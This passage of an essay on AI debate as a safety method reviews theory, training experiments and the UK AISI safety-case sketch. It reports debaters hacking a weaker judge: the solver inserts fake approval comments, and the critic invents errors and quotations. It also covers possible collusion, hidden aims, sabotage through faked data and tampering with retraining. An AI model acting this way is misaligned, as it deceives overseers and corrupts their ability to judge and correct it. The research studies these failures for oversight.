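All these theorems assume a zero-sum game between players who want only to win, so they don't rule out lying by a debater with a latent objective. In prover-estimator debate, the guaranteed reward for honesty can be very small. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, it is only 1/256, on a scale where a single ruling by the judge can be worth 1. If a false answer serves another aim that Alice values more than this, lying may still be her best choice.

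If Bob shares that aim, he can help her by declaring the false claim certain and keeping his later estimates consistent with this, while Alice never challenges them. Bob loses only 1/256. A safety case that relies on prover-estimator debate therefore needs separate evidence about the trained debaters' goals.

Bob's aims may matter less in the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. He only calculates weights and picks at random, and a trusted program could probably do both. Alice would still have to care about losing. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that may be unrealistic. Instead, a single AI system proves its claims to the judge. This works under two conditions, one of which is that the result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. That is a special case of low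 sensitivity, so Alice still needs a robust argument even though Bob's aims are no longer an issue.

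## What do debaters learn when they are trained against each other?

A model trained on thousands of verdicts may neither use the best strategies described in theorems about debate nor behave like models that are told how to argue. To find out how such a model behaves, Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Debate made the solver somewhat more accurate than training on the judge's verdicts alone, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. But the critic also learned to mislead the judge, and without a word limit it ruined the training.

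### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues wanted to reduce *judge hacking*, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the validation problems. The debaters' model starts training slightly below that level and soon passes it.

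The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers compared three ways of rewarding Alice:

- With the judge alone, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- In a debate, Bob first adds a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
- With known answers, a program checks Alice's answer and no judge is involved. This gives a rough upper limit for the other two methods.

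Each debater's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, written *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. The true answers are used only to measure the results, except in the third method. Each debater reasons in private before writing, so neither the judge nor its opponent sees how it chose its arguments.

A rising reward for Alice could mean that she is solving more problems or that she is fooling the judge more often. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

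MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Suppose that Alice gets 75 problems out of 100 right both early and late in training, but becomes more persuasive:

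| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's share of wins | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 94% | 0.34 |

Alice's reward goes up although her maths has not improved. The fall in MCC shows that she has been learning to hack the judge.

### How the judge held up

This is roughly what happened when Alice trained against the judge alone. Her reward kept rising, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. In debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

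| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers, but the whole gap is under five percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, though they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

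They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. This seems right, because someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop. The timing is harder to interpret because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning may have delayed some of the judge hacking.

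Alice's tricks against the lone judge were fairly crude. She wrote comments approving of her own work in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the 30% mark of training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one late example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague hears that letter 8 is finished and wonders how many orders are possible for typing the rest. Alice answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always arrives straight after lunch and is typed first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later or be finished already. The judge accepted Alice's solution, which included remarks that Bob could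 find no flaws in it and that the judge would follow it easily.

Tricks like this probably spread because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from known answers carried over much less well to new problems, but learning to please the judge was less affected. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

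Asking the judge to compare two solutions didn't help either. In a preliminary run, Alice hacked the judge even faster when it compared solutions than when it graded them one at a time. Kovařík had argued that comparing two answers is easier than grading one, but a judge can easily choose between two solutions and still choose the wrong one.

In debate, Alice didn't develop the same tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might become honest, forget how to catch lies, and start lying again. To look for such cycles, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first quarter. After that the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling.

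### The critic stops conceding

Most runs used a prompt that described Bob as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It told him to point out a decisive error if Alice was wrong and to confirm her solution if she was right. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. A prompt that only told him to find the strongest evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour.

The reason is Bob's payoff, which is 1 − *r*. If he confirms a correct solution, he gives up votes that an attack might have won. If Alice is right 75% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, Bob can win only 25% of debates. To win more, he has to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. As Alice becomes more accurate, Bob has fewer real errors to point out.

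Some of what Bob learned was useful, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate, Alice minimised an expression with a boundary value that the variables could never reach. Bob identified the mistake within his 100-word limit, and the judge checked it and ruled against her. He also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, and these complaints won him some votes but seldom a majority. In another debate, he invented a contradiction in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected his claim.

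When a critic always attacks, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it attacked. The judge can learn only from the parts of the critique it can check, much as a decision-maker hearing two experts who care only about winning can learn only from their verifiable evidence.

Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie, because the user keeps only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the best possible case regardless of the facts. They were less happy that he wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against Alice's "catastrophic" errors.

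In the runs without a word limit, Bob won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. This is probably because Alice's reward was close to zero whether her solution was right or wrong, so she could no longer learn from it which solutions were better. The word limits prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models probably leads to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players. They also recognise that a word limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

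### Does the length penalty create a common interest?

The penalty for an overlong critique falls on Bob alone and grows with each extra word. Strictly speaking, this makes the game non-zero-sum.

Suppose the limit is 100 words and Bob's penalty is 0.005 for each word over the limit. Alice's solution contains an error that takes 140 words to explain, so his penalty for explaining it is 0.2. If he doesn't mention the error, the votes split evenly.

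| Bob's choice | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the error out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Explains it and gains 15% of the votes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Explains it and gains 30% of the votes | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If the explanation would win only 15% of the votes, both debaters are better off when Bob says nothing. Alice and Bob had the same common interest in the ferry example, where a joint penalty for confusing the judge made silence the better choice. Here only Bob is penalized, but the penalty still discourages him from raising flaws that are hard to explain.

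If the explanation would win 30% of the votes, Bob gains by giving it. But suppose the two debaters swap roles after each debate. If both always explain such errors, each earns 0.60 as critic and 0.20 as solver, or 0.80 over two debates. If both keep quiet, each earns 1.00. Without the penalty, each would earn 1.00 either way, so only the penalty gives them a reason to cooperate by keeping quiet.

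The training gives the debaters little chance to collude. At each step, the program picks one turn, has the model write several versions of it, plays each debate to the end and reinforces the versions that earned the highest reward for the debater who wrote them. Alice's gain from Bob's silence therefore never reinforces that silence, and no debate affects the reward in a later one. When Bob stays within the word limit, the rewards add up to 1, so one debater can gain only at the other's expense. Collusion seems unlikely, and the main danger of the penalty is that debaters leave out useful criticism. Cutting Bob off at 100 words would keep the total constant, but he still couldn't explain the error.

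In a footnote, Kenton and colleagues write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. They expect this to hold at the start, when the systems are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and they rely on training to keep it that way.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues tested a larger gap between the judge and the debaters by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words. They then compared the judge alone, a debate with one critique, and a debate in which Alice could answer the critique.

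The judge was most reliable when Alice could rebut the critique and least reliable when it judged alone, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because the critique alone already kept it reliable.

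The arguments themselves got worse. When Alice could not reply, Bob mostly bluffed by making up quotations from her solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easy to sway. When Alice could reply, she also turned to bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Extra turns therefore helped even though neither side used them very honestly. Untrained debaters may need a different remedy, since in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with prompted debaters, the weakest judges did better with a cooperative discussion than with a debate.

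### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also gave the debaters dishonest instructions. They told Alice to work out the correct answer in private, then hide one subtle mistake that led to a different answer. At first Alice often obeyed, but sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one solution that contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

Training removed the habit. Alice's accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt but peaked at about the same level, both in debate and with the judge alone. By then Alice was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. The researchers think Alice did this because being right was the easier way to win.

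When Bob was told to mislead the weakened judge as well, he invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The judge became less reliable, but Alice still reached about the same peak accuracy as with normal prompts.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. When Alice follows an instruction to give a wrong answer, she loses votes whenever the judge notices the mistake, so training discourages her from following it. Training would not discourage a latent objective that she can serve by choosing among correct answers, because pursuing it loses her no votes. Bob's dishonesty may have lasted because he kept winning with it.

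### When the solver improves and the judge gets worse

Earlier training experiments could not show whether debate improves a solver's answers, because the researchers assigned the answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024), debaters argued about multiple-choice questions on a long text that the judge could not see, and each had an even chance of having to defend a wrong answer. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, which did not happen in consultancy. A hidden text helps honest debaters because they can quote it, but a solver doesn't have this advantage when its critic challenges its answer to a maths problem the judge can see.

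Another group trained solvers and critics on competition maths at about the same time as Kenton and colleagues. Their solver also became more accurate, and with a weak judge, it did better debating a critic than working without one. But the judge became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In a version with four turns, the critic first said the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

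A solver can improve even if the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones more often. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then earn five times as much reward on average, so training, which compares solutions with one another, can still favour them. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject every solution, they would all earn the same reward and the solver could not learn from them.

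Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the tasks and models. The other group used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the group artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder problems, so their model had room to improve as both solver and critic. This fits Bob's payoff, because a critic has more incentive to invent errors when there are few real ones to find.

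The length of the critiques probably mattered too, since a 768-token limit allows a much longer attack than a 150-word limit. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar failure when they removed their own limit, and Bob bluffed freely against their weakened judge. Both experiments therefore suggest that the payoff 1 − *r* teaches a critic to attack whether or not the solution is wrong, but the judges differed in how well they could withstand the attacks.

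### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model estimated the solver's chance of winning for each pair. They then imitated training, without changing any model's weights, by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best.

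In *best-of-n* selection, a player draws *n* outputs at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are *N* outputs and the best has rank *N*, the output of rank *k* is chosen with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10. A larger *n* therefore represents more training. The critic's outputs go through the same process, but it favours critiques that lower the solver's chance of winning. Because the two players have separate values of *n*, the researchers could optimise one player without optimising the other.

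The experiments used 28 hard questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs). On the programming questions, selecting solutions that pleased the judge lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference on average for any benchmark. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the solver extra time to think was more useful.

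This seems to conflict with a preliminary result from Kenton and colleagues, in which debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. A solver can learn what a fixed critic misses over many training steps, but it has little chance to do so when optimisation only means picking the best of ten solutions. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that an optimised critic might start to help once the solver has learned to beat the untrained one. Picking the best of ten can't fully test this, because it treats each question separately, so a trick learned on one question can't spread to others. The samples were also too noisy to detect a small benefit.

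A clear advantage of a frozen critic, if it were good enough, is that its payoff would not matter and training could not weaken an instruction to confirm correct solutions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested such a critic without training or selection. The critic could agree or disagree with the solver, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. They compared debate with consultancy, which has no critic.

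| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

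In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. For example, when gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairings, this explanation of when debate helps is plausible but far from established.

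Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further replies. The successful judges scored within three points of their critics, which suggests that they largely adopted the critics' opinions. Adopting a critic's opinion works when the critic is free to agree, but it would fail with a critic like Bob, who almost never agrees after training. Checking a critic and judge before training may therefore mislead a designer about how they will perform afterwards.

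### Payoffs that nobody has trained on

None of these experiments trained debaters under a payoff designed to give them a common interest, so they can't show whether shared rewards would produce the silence that Kovařík predicted or the candour that supporters of cooperative debate hope for. There is also little evidence on the more complex zero-sum protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks, and they present the results as a case of misaligned incentives.

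In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic, Bob, for the truth. They froze Alice and used the known answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to label Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for labelling them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from. A payoff that favours honesty may therefore achieve little if the judge doesn't respond to honest arguments.

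*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes training debaters under both a zero-sum payoff and a mixed one. Under the mixed payoff, if the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gets anything when they are right, and both lose when they are wrong.

The effect of the joint penalty would depend on who decides whether the debaters are wrong. If the designer uses known answers, a critic who notices an error loses by agreeing and wins by objecting, so the penalty encourages criticism. If the judge decides, the critic has to consider how persuasive the objection would be. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the judge would reject a flawed solution 20% of the time if Bob, the critic, agreed with it and 30% of the time if he objected. Agreeing earns him −0.2 on average and objecting earns him −0.4, so he agrees. Under Kenton and colleagues'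 payoff, he would earn 0.2 by agreeing and 0.3 by objecting, so he would object.

In this example, Bob objects only if he has more than a 40% chance of convincing the judge. This would discourage the nitpicking that Kenton and colleagues saw, because most attacks on correct solutions would no longer be worth making. It would also discourage true objections that the judge finds hard to follow. Alice would earn 0.4 if Bob objected and −0.2 if he agreed, so she would want him to object, and his silence would come from caution rather than collusion.

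## What must hold in training and use for honest debate to yield an honest system?

A proof that honesty wins a debate game applies to players whose only goal is to win. A developer who deploys a trained debater also has to show that training produced such a player, that it stays honest in use, and that its remaining mistakes won't cause serious harm.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), all at UK AISI, outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Several steps in the argument rely on research that nobody had done, and they wrote the sketch partly to identify the missing evidence.

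In their scenario, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman AI agent for its own research. Staff send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

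The safety case needs four claims, and a debater with aims besides winning threatens each of them:

| Claim | What a debater with another aim could do |
|---|---|
| At equilibrium, the game rewards correct answers, with few errors | Give up some reward to serve the other aim |
| Training has come close to that equilibrium | Leave some winning arguments untried |
| The error rate stays low in use | Behave differently when it is no longer in training |
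| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Make its errors where they do the most harm |

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a debater that picks whichever correct answer suits it would count as honest. They acknowledge that debate might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading.

### Does the game reward correct answers?

Nobody can check all the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out and a judge settles every branch. This procedure would take far too long to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and that those answers are mostly true.

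The first part fails if obfuscated arguments can win. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, would prevent this, but its guarantees turned out to need stable arguments. Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 proposal and the sketch, has since stressed that Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that he can't defend against. Using copies of one model is the easiest way to meet this condition, so switching to two different models to avoid a shared aim would weaken the guarantee.

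The second part could fail even if the debaters argued perfectly. Some truths rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, and such truths may be common in research. A false claim might also survive because Alice changes the meaning of a word between subclaims. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

The judges may be wrong as well. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Irving gives safety research as an example, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. In practice, the judge would often be a model that imitates people, so the developer also has to show that it imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the debaters.

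When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter worried that judges would face kinds of questions they had never considered, which people reason about slowly and often badly. A co-author broadly agreed and suggested protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from questions people usually get right. That would be safer, but the system would then leave unanswered some of the questions people most need help with.

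Relying on human judgement also limits which theorems a developer can use. For many problems that a computer could solve alone, one untrusted AI system can prove its answer to a judge who has little time. These proofs usually turn the problem into equations, which the judge tests at random points. Nobody can turn a person's judgement into such equations, and *How to Avoid Debate* notes that the earlier single-system results don't work when the computation has to consult people.

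For some harder problems, two colluding systems can be enough if they can communicate only through the judge, but that result fails in the same way. Both results hold again if two debaters compete, with cross-examination for the harder problems, and play a zero-sum game optimally. The proofs therefore depend on real opposition between the debaters once human judgement is involved, and a shared latent aim could remove that opposition.

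### Arguments that neither debater tries

Training can't reinforce an argument that neither debater ever makes, because that argument never earns a reward, however well it would have worked.

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies who each win half their debates. In one debate in ten, Alice's answer has a flaw that Bob could expose, which would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Both copies avoid that kind of argument, so the judge keeps accepting flawed answers and Bob's average score is 0.50 when it could be 0.54. The scores still add up to 1, and the training records contain no sign of the loss because neither copy has made the argument.

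When the debaters' rewards level off, the debaters have stopped gaining from the changes that training tries. Training may still not have reached equilibrium, because they might gain from changes it hasn't tried. For the same reason, the stable win rates that Kenton and colleagues observed don't establish equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. In the forum discussion, one of them said that this was also their answer to collusion. A debater that deliberately says nothing about a flaw could have earned more by mentioning it, so evidence that debaters are not missing out on such reward is some evidence against collusion.

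This argument fails if a shared bonus makes silence the strategy that earns the most reward. An exploration guarantee would then mean only that the debaters had found that strategy.

Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to sample many arguments from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debaters could be missing. Another is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not missed better strategies. But if Bob avoids the same arguments as Alice, more training might not lead him to them. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new techniques for examining the model's internals.

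A commenter argued that the strongest form of the guarantee would be almost as hard to achieve as alignment. It would have to make an AI system reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even a password it would never find by trial and error. He also thought that debaters would keep improving with more training, so a developer couldn't tell when they were good enough.

The password objection is strongest against a guarantee that has to hold in every case. Buhl and colleagues need only a limit on how much reward the debaters miss. But in the example above, Bob missed an average of only 0.04 in reward per debate even though the judge was misled one time in ten, so the limit would have to be tight.

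### Training that continues in use

A model that was honest in training may not stay honest in use. The questions may change, or the model may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore have the company regularly retrain the model with the same payoff as before. The company would use debate to assess every answer and every action, for instance by having debaters argue whether it was the right next step.

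This is why the safety case covers only *low-stakes* settings, a term Paul Christiano defined in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). In such a setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about how good decisions are on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition rules out systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, since retraining would come too late.

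Let *ρ* be the most that any one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the system can learn from one, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, that grows no faster than *ρk*√*T*. Buhl and colleagues add *ρε′T* for the share *ε′* of decisions that are wrong even near equilibrium. Leaving out constant factors, the loss per decision is

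*ρk* / √*T* + *ρε′*

Suppose a wrong decision wastes at most an hour, training lags ten decisions behind, and *ε′* is 1%. Over 10,000 decisions, the first term is six minutes per decision and the second is 36 seconds. Over a million decisions, the first term also falls to 36 seconds, but the second doesn't change. Continued training can make the time lost adapting to new questions negligible, but it doesn't remove the errors that the debate game allows.

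Christiano acknowledged that such a bound is hard to prove for neural networks, because the standard proof requires a simpler (convex) training problem, but he thought it reasonable to expect something similar. He also warned that low stakes don't make a situation safe, since society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

A debater with another aim can still do damage under continued training. Retraining does nothing to discourage errors the judge can't detect. The system might also tamper with the training or persuade staff to relax the arrangement. In the forum discussion, one author said the sketch hadn't emphasised this danger enough and called the claim about low stakes its weakest part.

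### A hundred wrong answers

Suppose the agent carries out 10,000 tasks and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. If each error wastes an hour, the company loses 100 hours. It hardly matters which tasks went wrong, so the company only needs a limit on the agent's average error rate.

If one wrong answer could cause a disaster, the same limit is useless. If errors are independent, the agent has practically no chance of completing 10,000 tasks without making one. A 99% chance of making none would require an error rate of about one in a million.

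The research agent is meant to fall between these cases. Because they can't tell which errors the judge will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each one. They then argue that sabotage would take at least some number *Z* of bad actions, more than the agent can manage before the company resets the data centre. Suppose the 10,000 tasks fall into 100 separate runs of 100, and sabotage takes ten errors in the same run:

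| How the errors occur | Average error rate | Runs with at least ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | Almost certainly none (the chance of even one is below 1 in 100,000) |
| Ten in each of ten runs, none in the others | 1% | 10 |

An agent that makes honest mistakes will produce results like those in the first row. An agent that could advance its aims through sabotage has a reason to produce results like those in the second, so the 1% limit has to hold within each run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for one run to build on another, but Buhl and colleagues note that runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same underlying system.

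The proposal adds a further check on the final paper. A version of the model that the company trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three is 0.1%. But if it passes because the judge has a blind spot, the debates aren't independent, and it may pass all three.

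### When one failure matters

In a high-stakes setting, where even a few errors can cause great harm, two of the four claims fail. Retraining may come too late to keep the error rate low, and the errors that remain are unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in such settings.

Buhl and colleagues have some ideas for extending the case. The company could debate several candidate actions, and train on them, before the agent carries one out. Methods for finding situations in which a model behaves badly, which might help with exploration, could also show in advance how it would behave in use. And people may make fewer mistakes when judging the most serious errors, so the errors they miss would be mostly harmless. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in any of this, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current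 techniques.

Their main hope for low-stakes systems is that these could safely do research on aligning more powerful ones. Three of the four later co-wrote a more pessimistic analysis of that plan, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It concerns agents that produce the evidence on whether their successor is safe to use. Even agents with no hidden aims will make mistakes, and if developers train them for human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

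Evidence from several studies is also hard to combine, because their errors may be correlated. Suppose ten studies all find that the next system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues write that debate has no good solution for this. Releasing the next system could also be irreversible, which makes the decision high-stakes even if every study behind it came from a low-stakes setting.

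Correct answers may not be enough for alignment either. Buhl and colleagues list as an open problem how far honest answers from a model that isn't pretending to be aligned lead to aligned actions. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* rejects the argument that a truthful model would solve alignment because one could ask it what to do.
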